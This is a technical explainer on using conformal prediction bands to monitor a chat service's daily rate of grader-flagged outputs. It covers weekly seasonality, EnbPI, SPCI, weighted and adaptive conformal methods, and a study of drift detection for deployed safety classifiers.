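| Band | Half-width on weekdays, in flags | Half-width at weekends, in flags | Weekday coverage | Weekend coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
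| Constant centre, one limit | 40 | 40 | 98% | 70% |
| Seasonal centre, one limit | 37 | 37 | 98% | 71% |
| Constant centre, separate limits | 28 | 63 | 90% | 90% |
| Seasonal centre and spread, one limit | 26 | 58 | 90% | 90% |

Forecasting only the means barely reduces the unevenness here, because most of it comes from the larger spread at weekends. It would be enough for a service whose weekends differed from weekdays only in their mean.

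The last row depends on good estimates of the spread. The 60 earlier days contain about 17 weekend days, so the estimated weekend standard deviation could easily be 18% too low. Weekend coverage would then drop to about 85%, and weekday coverage would rise to 92%. Scaling also assumes that weekday and weekend scores have the same distribution once divided by their spreads. Separate limits do not require this assumption. With two groups, the operator can combine the remedies by scaling the errors and then ranking them within each group. With seven groups or a very small α, a single ranking of scaled errors is more practical.

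*Conformal time series decomposition with component-wise exchangeability* (2024) splits a series into components and chooses a conformal method for each.

### Terms, holidays and launches

The chat service's 259 days of data do not cover a full year, so they are not enough to distinguish a summer dip from a lasting decline. Reordering the data cannot supply the missing months. Copilot's sample has the same limitation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found programming much more common in January than in September and attribute the change to broader habits and new users, but nine months of data are too few to rule out a seasonal effect.

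Bands for single dates are even harder to calibrate. A group of only Christmas Days would need nine years of data to give a finite 90% band. A group of all public holidays, at about ten a year, would have enough data within a year, but this assumes that New Year's Day is exchangeable with a bank holiday in August. A product launch day may have no comparable predecessor.

On such dates, it seems more honest to suspend the automatic verdict and have someone inspect the flagged outputs. The operator should list the dates in advance and leave them out of the calibration set, because removing days after seeing that their rates were high would make the band too narrow. Tracking rates separately for each type of request also helps, although July's homework questions may still differ from May's.

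### EnbPI

Even a good seasonal forecast leaves errors that depend on one another. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) introduced ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI), a method that uses recent errors to update its prediction band.

1. Draw random resamples of the T training days, in blocks to preserve dependence, and fit a forecasting model to each. Xu and Xie find 20 to 50 models sufficient.
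2. For each training day, average the forecasts of the models that did not see that day, and record the error.
3. Forecast the new day by averaging the models, and add a low and a high quantile of the latest T errors to get the band. Choose the pair of quantiles that gives the narrowest band with a share 1−α of the errors between them.
4. Once the day's value arrives, add its error to the list and drop the oldest. Keep the models as they are.

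This avoids splitting the data, so the chat service could use all 259 days for both fitting and calibration.

The theory assumes that each value is a fixed function of known features plus an error. If the errors are independent with a common distribution, the coverage for given features differs from 1−α by at most

12√(log(16T)/T) + 4(L + 1)(δ^(2/3) + δ),

where L limits the density of the errors and δ limits the forecaster's error, both on average over the training days and on the new day. Similar bounds hold for strongly mixing errors. For T = 259 the first term alone is 2.15, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the chat service. Coverage approaches the target in long records only if δ goes to zero, a consistency condition like the one for the block method.

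In the main experiment, Xu and Xie predicted hourly solar radiation in Atlanta during 2018. Trained on the first tenth of the data, with past radiation as the only feature, EnbPI covered 89.3% of later values against a target of 90%. A similar ensemble method that never updates its errors covered 74.7%. The training data came entirely from winter, so the comparison mainly shows the danger of calibrating in one season and predicting in another. Even EnbPI had much poorer coverage around August when it was trained on January to March and predicted five hours at a time, with a quarter of the data missing.

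Adding indicators for the hour of day to the forecaster halved EnbPI's average interval width from 100 to 50 and raised coverage from 86% to 90%. The test used the last 2,000 hours, with 80% for training.

### SPCI

EnbPI treats the latest T errors as equally relevant. If yesterday's error was large and positive, today's probably will be too, so the band should move up. To account for this, *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Xu and Xie, 2022) introduces SPCI, which predicts the quantiles of the next error from the last few errors. SPCI uses a quantile random forest, a collection of decision trees that gives more weight to past errors that followed a similar run of errors, and refits it every time a new error arrives. With at least seven past errors as inputs, the forest can also pick up a weekly pattern that the forecaster missed.

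Xu and Xie prove that coverage given the features approaches 1−α as the record grows. They assume that the dependence between errors fades and follows the same pattern throughout, that no past error keeps a large weight in the forest, and that the distribution of the next error changes smoothly with the previous ones. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so an operator can't use it to work out how close coverage is to 1−α after 199 days. Their finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data applies only to a special version of the method that reduces to split conformal prediction.

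The experiments compare average widths at a 90% target.

| Data | SPCI coverage | SPCI width | EnbPI coverage | EnbPI width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 95% | 2.65 | 93% | 6.38 |
| Electricity | 93% | 0.22 | 91% | 0.32 |
| Solar radiation | 91% | 47.6 | 88% | 49.0 |

The gain on wind speed is the largest but is based on the least data. The series covers one week at 15-minute intervals, and the last fifth, which was used for testing, covers less than a day and a half. In a simulation with a cycle of 12 steps, SPCI's band was less than half as wide as EnbPI's. When the forecaster had no information about the cycle, SPCI's band widened only from 11.2 to 13.0.

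SPCI performs worse when the process itself changes. Its coverage fell to 87% on a simulated series with two abrupt changes, and Xu and Xie had to lower α to 7.5% to restore 90%. On the solar data, SPCI's band was 71 wide without hour indicators, while EnbPI's was 50 wide with them. An operator should therefore include calendar variables in the forecasting model before trying a more elaborate calibration method.

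### What a narrower band is worth to a monitor

If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.69, as in the earlier autoregression, and we ignore the weekly cycle, centring the band on a forecast from the previous day's count instead of on a constant reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 24.7 to 17.9 flags and the half-width of the band from 41 to 29. After a lasting rise of 36 flags, the chance of an alarm on the first day is 64% with the forecast and 43% with the constant centre. From the second day on, the forecast includes 69% of the rise, so the daily chance of an alarm drops to 17%, while with the constant centre it stays at 43%.

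SPCI has the same weakness, because after a run of positive errors it predicts another. A narrow band based on recent values can therefore detect sudden jumps, but an operator who also wants to detect a lasting rise needs a second band whose forecast uses only the calendar.

Poor forecasts make any band less sensitive. If they add independent errors with a standard deviation of 12 flags to the weekday noise of 16, the total standard deviation is 20, and the band's half-width grows from 26 to 33 flags. The chance of noticing a 15% rise on a given weekday falls from 71% to 54%, although coverage is still 90%. *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) makes a similar point about EnbPI. If the process changes and the models no longer fit, a short window of recent errors can restore coverage, but only by widening the band.

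The choice of model can matter more than the conformal method. When Xu and Xie used EnbPI to find anomalies in California traffic, it detected 81% of those at one sensor with a neural network but only 8% with a random forest. Their labelling formula marked 36% of that sensor's readings as anomalies, so the result may not carry over to rare faults.

### Signs of trouble

Before a band goes live, the operator can check which days of the week produced the 19 calibration scores above the limit. Without a weekly cycle, about five of them should fall on the 56 weekend days, compared with about 16 in the example with a constant centre. Once the band is running, the operator can also count misses by day of the week, though a few weeks of data contain too few misses for a firm conclusion.

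Another check is the autocorrelation at lag 7, the correlation between forecast errors a week apart. For 199 independent errors, it should lie within about ±0.14 95% of the time. Short-range dependence can raise it slightly, to 0.07 in the autoregression above, so the clearest sign of a weekly cycle is autocorrelations at lags 7 and 14 that are distinctly higher than those at neighboring lags.

The operator should repeat this check with the absolute errors. In the example, subtracting the weekday and weekend means removes the errors' correlation at lag 7, but their absolute values still have a lag-7 correlation of about 0.2 because weekends remain more variable. A plot of the ordinary errors would show no problem, even though the band would still miss three in ten weekend days.

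Misses that cluster on Mondays may result from how a dashboard defines a day. Many dashboards start each day at midnight UTC, which is 7 or 8 p.m. on the US East Coast. On these dashboards, much of the Sunday-evening homework traffic that OpenAI describes would count toward Monday.

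## Gradual shifts in usage

The people who use a chat service, and what they ask of it, change over months. This moves the flagged-output rate even if the model handles every type of request exactly as before. Suppose the grader flags 0.02% of coding conversations and 0.20% of ordinary chats. If each type makes up half of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.11%, or 220 flags in 200,000 conversations. If coding grows to 70% of traffic, the rate falls to

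0.7 × 0.02% + 0.3 × 0.20% = 0.074%,

or 148 flags. With day-to-day variation of 8% of the level, as in the running example, a 90% band calibrated before the change runs from about 182 to 258 flags. After the change, about 98% of days fall below it.

A change in the traffic mix can also hide a fault. With coding at 70% of traffic, a rise in the rate for ordinary chats from 0.20% to 0.32% would bring the overall rate back to 0.11%, in the middle of the old band.

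### Standardising to a fixed mix

Epidemiologists who compare death rates between a young and an old population first give both the same age structure. The operator can do the same with types of request. Let π_g be a fixed reference share for type g, and r_g the day's flag rate for that type. The standardised rate is

Σ π_g r_g.

With reference shares of 50% each, the growth in coding leaves the standardised rate at 0.11%, while the fault in ordinary chats raises it to 0.17%. The operator then builds the band from standardised rates instead of raw ones. Their binomial variance is Σ π_g² c_g(1 − c_g)/N_g, where c_g is the usual rate for type g and N_g is the number of conversations of that type on the day. This variance grows as the actual mix moves away from the reference. The binomial standard deviation is 0.0074 percentage points with an even split, 0.0093 with 30% chat, and 0.022 with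 5% chat, because 10,000 conversations then receive half of the total weight. At that point the operator should choose a new reference mix. An operator who has kept daily counts by type can recompute all 199 calibration days with the new mix, so calibration doesn't have to start again.

Standardising removes only the effect of changes in the mix of conversation types that the operator distinguishes. If health questions become more common within ordinary chat, the standardised rate still moves. A new version of the classifier that sorts conversations into types can also shift the rate, just as a new grader can.

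Separate bands for each type detect faults that a combined rate dilutes. If the flag rate for coding doubled, the standardised rate would rise only from 0.11% to 0.12%, well inside its band. With an even split, the coding count would rise from 20 flags a day to 40 and fall outside its own band nearly every day. However, monitoring each type separately leads to more false alarms or requires wider bands. With 20 types and a total α of 10%, the Bonferroni correction sets α at 0.5% for each band, the lowest value that 199 days allow.

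### Giving recent days more weight

Often the operator doesn't know what is changing, only that recent days resemble tomorrow more than older ones do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator give each calibration day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. The new day has weight 1. The limit q is the smallest score such that the calibration days scoring q or less have at least a fraction 1−α of the total weight, which includes the new day's weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary band.

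Let Z be the whole series of n+1 days, and Zⁱ the same series with day i and the new day swapped. Whatever the distribution of the series, coverage is at least 1−α minus

Σ wᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where TV is the total variation distance and both sums run over the calibration days. If the days are exchangeable, every distance is zero, so the weights cost no guaranteed coverage.

To see why, we call a position in a list of n+1 scores extreme if its score exceeds the list's weighted (1−α)-quantile. Extreme positions hold at most a share α of the weight in any list. If the new score misses the band and we swap it with the score of day i, position i is extreme in the swapped list, because no old day weighs more than the new one. The chance of a miss is therefore at most the chance that position i is extreme in the swapped series. The same chance in the original series differs by at most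 TV(Z, Zⁱ). Averaging over all positions, in proportion to their weights, bounds the chance of a miss by α plus the loss above.

For independent days, TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of day i and the new day, because the swap puts two days in the wrong place. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.001 a day. Normally distributed counts with a standard deviation of 24.7 could then rise by up to one flag every 16 days, or about 12 flags over the calibration record. The table compares three sets of weights, where k is the number of days before the new day. The effective number of days, (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ², is a common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted days would give an equally precise limit.

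| Weight of a day k days back | Largest loss of coverage | Guaranteed coverage | Effective number of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 | 70% | 199 |
| 0.99ᵏ | 0.136 | 76% | 152 |
| 0.95ᵏ | 0.038 | 86% | 39 |

Barber and colleagues also give a simpler bound, 2ε/(1−ρ), for weights ρᵏ and a drift of ε a day. It equals 0.20 and 0.04 for the last two rows, so under this bound weights of 0.99ᵏ look no better than equal weights. The simpler bound allows for an endless record, whereas the chat service's record goes back only 199 days.

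With weights of 0.95ᵏ, the weighted average age of a calibration day is 20 days, and the new day alone holds 5% of the total weight. The band is therefore infinite for any α below 5%. At α = 10%, only another 5% of the weight may lie above the limit. One recent day holds about that much, so a single bad day last week can determine the band's width. Even without drift, average coverage can be anywhere from 90% to 95%.

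When drift is this slow, weighting is less urgent than the guarantee suggests. If the level rises steadily by one flag every 16 days and the centre comes from the 60 days before calibration, the ordinary band still covers day 200 about 87% of the time, well above the guaranteed 70%. With weighting, the operator would give up most of the record to recover three percentage points of coverage.

Faster drift does more damage to coverage. Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 2,000 simulated observations from a regression whose coefficients changed steadily, and on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Both experiments had a target coverage of 90% and gave an observation from k steps earlier a weight of 0.99ᵏ.

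| Method | Coverage, simulated drift | Width | Coverage, electricity | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 3.73 | 85.2% | 0.565 |
| Weighted scores | 88.8% | 4.29 | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Weighted scores and weighted regression | 90.7% | 3.45 | 89.3% | 0.527 |

Weighting only the scores restored coverage by widening the band. When the regression also gave more weight to recent data, the band was narrower than the original, which is a clear improvement for forecasting.

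Barber and Pananjady point out that the swap-based loss can be large in a series with strong short-term dependence, even without drift. In the autoregression where neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.69, swapping day 100 with day 200 puts a nearly unrelated value between days 99 and 101. A lower bound that Barber and colleagues derive for autoregressions implies that this swap changes the joint distribution by at least 0.24. With equal weights, the formula therefore guarantees at most about 66% coverage, even though the series is stationary. The argument based on switch coefficients guarantees about 84%.

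The formula also holds with the vector of scores in place of the raw data, which can make the loss much smaller. Barber and colleagues give the example of a regression with strongly dependent inputs and independent errors, where swapping two observations noticeably changes the distribution of the inputs but hardly changes that of the scores. An operator whose forecast leaves nearly independent errors can therefore rely on the formula more than one whose scores are distances from a constant.

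### Weights from likelihood ratios

If the operator can observe what has changed, the weights can reflect it directly. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, consider a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the distribution of the outcome for any given input as it was. They weight each calibration point by the likelihood ratio of its input x,

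w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data,

and give the new point its own ratio as well. If the points are independent and the ratio is correct, coverage is at least 1−α with no loss term, however large the shift. The new data may not contain inputs that were impossible before.

The calculation is easy for two types of request, and Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate it with two groups. If coding grows from 50% to 70% of traffic, each old coding conversation gets weight 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each old chat gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the weighted calibration set matches the new mix. The weights assume that only the mix has changed. If the model also gets worse at ordinary chats, that assumption fails and coverage can drop, which is useful in a monitor because the drop can reveal the problem. Prinster and colleagues' monitor relies on weights of this kind.

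These weights apply to single conversations and don't transfer well to a band built from days. The input to such a band is the day's mix, and the calibration set has only 199 days. Suppose the coding share used to vary around 50% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If it now varies around 53%, likelihood-ratio weights leave an effective sample size of 73 days. At 56% they leave fewer than four, and at 70% no past day is comparable and the band is infinite. Standardising handles the same shift easily because it uses the operator's knowledge that a day's rate is an average over types.

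In most applications the ratio is unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, then p/(1−p) is proportional to the ratio, and the unknown constant cancels out. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables, and resampled the test data to create a shift. Over 5,000 trials with a 90% target, the unweighted band covered 82.2% of shifted points on average. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with estimated ratios. Coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

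Even with only five variables, one of the classifiers Tibshirani and colleagues used, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. That would mean an infinite weight, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. With thousands of variables and a few hundred examples, a classifier can nearly always find some combination that separates old inputs from new ones, whether or not it means anything. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem if the shift works through a simple variable. If only the shares of a few groups have changed, and inputs within each group look as they did before, each input's weight is its group's new share divided by its old share.

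### A test on deployed safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried both detection and reweighting on models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. The detection experiment combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 cells. Two classifiers were small fine-tuned models, one of them DeBERTa, and two were large models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each cell, the classifier received 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with the first 100 or 200, using the largest difference between their cumulative distributions.

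In 694 of 800 cells (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. In the other 106 cells, the monitor raised an alarm before the shift began, on the stream without a shift, or both; none of these cells was a missed shift.

These figures are for a sudden, large change. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so the monitor had to detect a change in content rather than a gradual loss of accuracy. A few runs with DeBERTa and paraphrased prompts come closer to gradual drift. In those runs, the delay was about 28 prompts when the change was sudden, 94 when the new prompts replaced the old ones over 50 prompts, and 210 when they did so over 200.

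False alarms matter more for a service whose usage changes. Leong also ran DeBERTa on harmless traffic from several sources, including code and creative writing, and the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because each source has its own typical scores. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A threshold set on one mix of harmless requests is therefore unreliable for another.

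The reweighting experiment went worse. After an alarm, Leong's system weights the calibration examples by likelihood ratios, which it estimates by logistic regression on embeddings (the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers with which the classifiers represent a text), and limits the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so all 300 calibration examples got the minimum weight of 0.1, and reweighting had no effect. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this failure, because equal weights give it its highest possible value, 300, which an operator would normally find reassuring. Only DeBERTa kept informative weights, and reweighting raised its coverage on paraphrased prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%.

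Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, made the weights informative again. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' weights did with 128. Leong measured coverage after this change only on the jailbreak prompts.

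It is unclear how much of the recovered coverage is useful, because a prediction set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" is always right, and Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both. The theorem on covariate shift also doesn't apply, since the calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful. The collapse of the weights is better established. In a control without shift, Leong split ordinary prompts at random into two groups. For one of the classifiers with collapsed weights, the regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other data. Before trusting estimated weights, an operator can run the same check and count how many of the weights are at the minimum.

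### Sliding windows

A sliding window keeps the latest m days and drops the rest. Stocker and colleagues describe it as the simplest weighting scheme, with weights of one and zero. If the days are independent and drift by at most ε a day, coverage falls by at most εm. With ε = 0.001 and a window of 39 days, that is at most 3.9 percentage points. Weights of 0.95ᵏ give almost the same bound and the same effective number of days. The window seems preferable here because the operator can explain it in one sentence and its limit is the 36th smallest of 39 scores.

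A calibration window has to move forward as new data arrive. Stocker and colleagues simulated a lasting jump in the mean and calibrated unweighted, weighted and windowed 90% bands only on data from before the jump. Coverage fell to 84% for the unweighted band, which used all 300 calibration points, and to 81% for the windowed band, which used the latest 50. EnbPI, which kept replacing old errors with new ones, stayed near 90%. The exponentially weighted band also stayed near 90%, which is hard to explain because all of its calibration scores predate the jump.

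The shortest window would be best if εm were the only concern. A nine-day window loses less than one point, but its limit is the largest of nine scores, so the coverage of a single band has a standard deviation of nine points. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, takes this noise into account. The theory assumes local stationarity, meaning that the score distribution can change only smoothly. In the simplest case, the distributions of two scores k steps apart in a record of length T differ by at most Lk/T, where L is a constant. The theory also assumes that dependence between scores fades as the time between them grows, and that the density of the scores near the limit is neither zero nor unbounded.

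Coverage then differs from its target by at most the sum of four terms: the noise in a limit estimated from m dependent scores, which shrinks like 1/√m; the drift within the window, Lm/T; a small remainder from approximating the quantile; and the error of the forecasting model. Choosing m to balance noise against drift gives a window proportional to T^(2/3) and makes both of those terms proportional to T^(−1/3).

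An operator shouldn't apply the T^(2/3) rule literally, because it assumes that a longer record comes with slower drift per day. If the drift is 0.001 a day regardless, and the days are independent, the two main terms are at best

1/(2√m) + 0.001m.

The sum is smallest at about 40 days, whether the record covers 199 days or 2,000. Even there it is 12 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak.

Halkiewicz's theorem that no conformal method can improve on the rate T^(−1/3) can't hold as stated. A rule that ignores the data and returns an infinite band nine times in ten, and an empty one otherwise, covers exactly 90% of the time under any drift. For independent days whose total variation distances obey the same bound Lk/T, the swap argument also gives a faster rate, T^(−1/2), with a window of about √T days. The T^(2/3) rule is better understood as a way to keep the limit close to its ideal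 value than as the best choice for average coverage.

In tests on six economic, financial and electricity series, a moving window beat the full history in 31 of 36 comparisons on a score that penalises both wide bands and misses. Coverage one step ahead stayed within two percentage points of 90%. The best window ranged from 17 days for the S&P 500 share index, the shortest that Halkiewicz tried, to 1,748 observations for electricity load. The T^(2/3) benchmark was 338 for the S&P 500 and 377 for electricity load. The method takes the 90% quantile of the m scores without the "+1" correction, so with 17 scores it uses the 16th smallest, which would cover 16/18, or 88.9%, of days if the days were exchangeable. Observed coverage on the three financial series was between 88.3% and 89.0%. The main failure was in forecasting US unemployment 22 months ahead, where coverage fell to 81%.

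A monitor that uses a moving window can miss a gradual change. A rise of one flag every 16 days adds up to 23 flags in a year, nearly 10% of the chat service's level, but no day looks unusual if the centre and the window both move with the rise. An operator who uses a window should therefore also compare the standardised rate with a fixed reference from, say, a year earlier, and look for the cause of any lasting difference.

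### Why some limit on change is necessary

All of these guarantees depend on an assumption about how the new day relates to the past, such as slow drift, a known change in the inputs or smoothly changing scores. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new day bears no resemblance to the calibration data.

The operator has to set the band from past data. If tomorrow's flag rate can be anything, then for any value y between 0% and 100%, the rate might be y for certain. To guarantee 90% coverage in every such case, the band must contain each y with probability at least 90%. Adding up these probabilities over all values of y gives the band's expected length, so the band must span at least 90% of the range on average. For the chat service, that is an average width of at least 180,000 flags, even after 199 perfectly calm days.

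An operator who is unwilling to limit how fast the service can change has to give up the guarantee for the next day, but can still get a guarantee on the share of misses over a long run of days.

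## Bands that adjust themselves after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) provides a long-run guarantee of this kind by widening the band after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method. The operator still aims for a miss rate of α, but sets each day's limit with a working level α_t. After day t, the level becomes

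α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by half a point, so nine hits offset one miss. The limit is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α_t)⌉-th smallest calibration score, as before, so a low enough α_t makes the band infinite. If α_t reaches 1, the band is empty.

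### The bound on the average miss rate

Let M be the number of misses in the first T days. Adding up the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − M).

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is below 0, the band is infinite, so the next day is a hit and the level rises. When it is above 1, the band is empty, so the next day is a miss and the level falls. Every step is smaller than γ, which keeps α_t between −γ and 1+γ. Solving for M and dividing by T then gives

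|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This argument uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of values, even one chosen by an adversary who knows the rule.

Over 365 days starting from α₁ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.50 for γ = 0.005 and 0.05 for γ = 0.05. The bound for the smaller step allows any average miss rate from 0% to 60%. Most of this slack is on the side of too few misses, because the level starts close to 0 and far from 1. The equation for α_{T+1} limits the year's misses to 57 for γ = 0.005 and 39 for γ = 0.05, compared with about 36 at the target rate.

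A larger γ always tightens the bound, but it can make the bands worse. With γ = 1, the bound is half a percentage point, but a single miss at α_t = 0.1 leads to nine infinite bands in a row.

The guarantee concerns the average over many days and does not give a probability for tomorrow, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee. The rule mentioned earlier, which ignores the data and returns nine infinite bands for every empty one, satisfies it.

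### A lasting jump

Suppose the chat service's flags double overnight, from 240 to 480 a day, and stay there. The operator uses γ = 0.05 with the fixed set of 199 calibration days, and α_t is 0.1 on the day of the jump. Even the largest calibration score, 2.81, puts the band's upper limit at only 309 flags, so every finite band misses.

| Day after the jump | α_t | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
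| 1 | 0.100 | 180th smallest score | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 189th smallest score | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 198th smallest score | Miss |
| 4 to 11 | −0.035 to 0.000 | Infinite | Eight hits |
| 12 | 0.005 | 199th smallest score | Miss |
| 13 to 21 | −0.040 to 0.000 | Infinite | Nine hits |
| 22 | 0.005 | 199th smallest score | Miss |

Three misses push α_t below zero, and it then rises by 0.005 a day. The band is infinite for eight days rather than seven because at α_t = 0 the formula still requires a 200th score. Coverage is certain on day 11, when the band is still infinite, but practically impossible on day 12, when it is finite again. The band misses that day and every tenth day after it. Over a year it misses 39 times, so its realised coverage is 89%, but all 326 hits come from infinite bands.

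With γ = 0.005, the band misses 22 times in a row before it first becomes infinite, and then follows the same ten-day pattern.

The level α_t keeps moving even if the service never changes. If the days are independent and the calibration set is typical, its standard deviation is about five percentage points for γ = 0.05 and 1.5 points for γ = 0.005. With the larger step size, the band would be infinite on about four ordinary days a year.

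### Choosing a step size

With a small γ the band adapts slowly, while with a large one its width becomes erratic. Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off for data whose distribution depends on a hidden state, with a fixed score and calibration set. Let d be the average daily change in the level that would give the target miss rate. Their bound on the squared error of the daily miss rate is smallest when γ = √(2d), so a d of 0.001 gives a γ of about 0.045. The operator doesn't know d, however. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments because it kept α_t fairly stable while allowing it to adapt to the shifts they observed.

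In one experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using the latest 1,250 trading days both to fit the model and to calibrate the band. They report that ACI performed well on all 12. They plot four stocks on which a band with a constant α clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On these four, ACI's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would if misses were independent with probability 10%. When they stopped dividing the errors by the predicted volatility, coverage varied much more, so adaptation did not make up for a poor score.

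A 500-day average is a lenient test. The band in the example above would pass it within a year and a half of the jump, even though it is infinitely wide on nearly nine days in ten.

To avoid having to choose one step size, Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and use a weighted average of their levels. The weights depend on how well each copy has done recently. Let β_t be the largest level at which the band would still have contained the day's value, which is roughly the day's conformal p-value. A copy with level a has a loss of

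- (1−α)(a − β_t) if a is above β_t, so that its band missed, and
- α(β_t − a) otherwise.

At α = 10%, a band that is too narrow incurs nine times the loss of one that is too wide by the same margin, measured in levels. Copies with low losses gain weight, but every copy keeps some weight, so one with a large step size can quickly dominate after a sudden shift.

The theory limits how much the average loss over any stretch of a chosen length can exceed the average loss of an ideal level that moves with the data. The bound is small if the stretch is long and the ideal level moves little within it. Gibbs and Candès tune the weights for stretches of 500 observations, which would be about 16 months of daily rates.

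In a simulation that alternated between small and large jumps, this method changed its step size faster than AgACI, an earlier method that weights all past losses similarly. AgACI was slow to raise its step size when the jumps grew and never lowered it when they shrank. On data without shift, AgACI performed slightly better. The drawback of adapting locally is that the exact long-run guarantee holds only if the settings that control the weights decay to zero. Gibbs and Candès found a long-run bias with constant settings, but it was too small to matter in their examples.

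### Avoiding infinite bands

ACI produces infinite bands because it adjusts a level, and a low enough level has no corresponding calibration score. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the limit q_t on the scores directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

They call this quantile tracking. If all scores lie between −b and b, the average miss rate is within (b + η)/(ηT) of α, and the operator doesn't need to know b. They usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score. After the chat service's flags double, typical scores are about 9.7. The limit starts at 1.66 and rises by almost 0.9 with each miss, so the band misses about nine times in a row before it reaches the new level. The band remains finite, but by then it stretches from nearly zero to about 480 flags around the old centre.

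In a test on Amazon's share price, ACI and quantile tracking both kept coverage close to 90% with large step sizes, but ACI did so by frequently returning infinite bands. Capping ACI's bands at a finite width removes its coverage guarantee, because the proof relies on infinite bands to ensure hits.

Quantile tracking is the proportional part of a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that corrects a process using its current error, its accumulated error and a prediction of where it is heading. The integral part adds a correction that grows with the total excess of misses and becomes large enough to force a hit if the excess gets too big. This guarantees long-run coverage even if the scores are unbounded. But because the integral part counts errors from the whole record, recent coverage late in a long series can be poor even when the overall average is right. Angelopoulos and colleagues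 suspect that this explains the growing swings in coverage towards the end of their test on Google's share price, and they suggest counting only recent errors.

The third part, called a scorecaster, is a second model that predicts the next limit. It can correct patterns that the original forecaster misses, such as higher errors every Friday. For the winter of 2020–21, the 80% bands from the official ensemble forecast of Covid-19 deaths in California missed in eight weeks out of ten. With a scorecaster that learned from errors in all 50 states, the bands missed in three. If the scores contain no pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise. The long-run guarantee holds for any scorecaster with bounded output, so it can't be used to tell a good one from a bad one.

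### Letting the band settle

A constant step size prevents the band from settling even if the data are independent and their distribution never changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that under these conditions, if scores are bounded and α is rational, a quantile tracker returns bands with 0% coverage and bands with 100% coverage infinitely often. Both can still be very rare. In the chat service, ACI with γ = 0.05 reaches 100% coverage on a few days a year, but reaching 0% would take about 180 hits in a row with ever narrower bands.

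The remedy is a step that shrinks like t^(−1/2−ε), for a small positive ε. If the data are independent and share a common distribution, the limit converges to its ideal value, and coverage converges to 1−α if the scores are also continuous. For any sequence of scores between 0 and B, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η₁)/(η_T·T). This bound still goes to zero, though more slowly than with a constant step.

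Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a constant step of 0.05 with a decaying step of t^(−0.6) on Australian electricity demand and on shuffled images. The constant step kept coverage closer to 90% over rolling windows of 1,000 observations, but they argue that this apparent advantage comes from overcorrection. Even ideal bands sometimes miss several times in a row by chance, and the constant step responds by making the bands far too wide. When they estimated the coverage of individual bands on separate data, it was much steadier with the decaying step. Very even coverage over a rolling window is therefore not a sign that each day's band is right.

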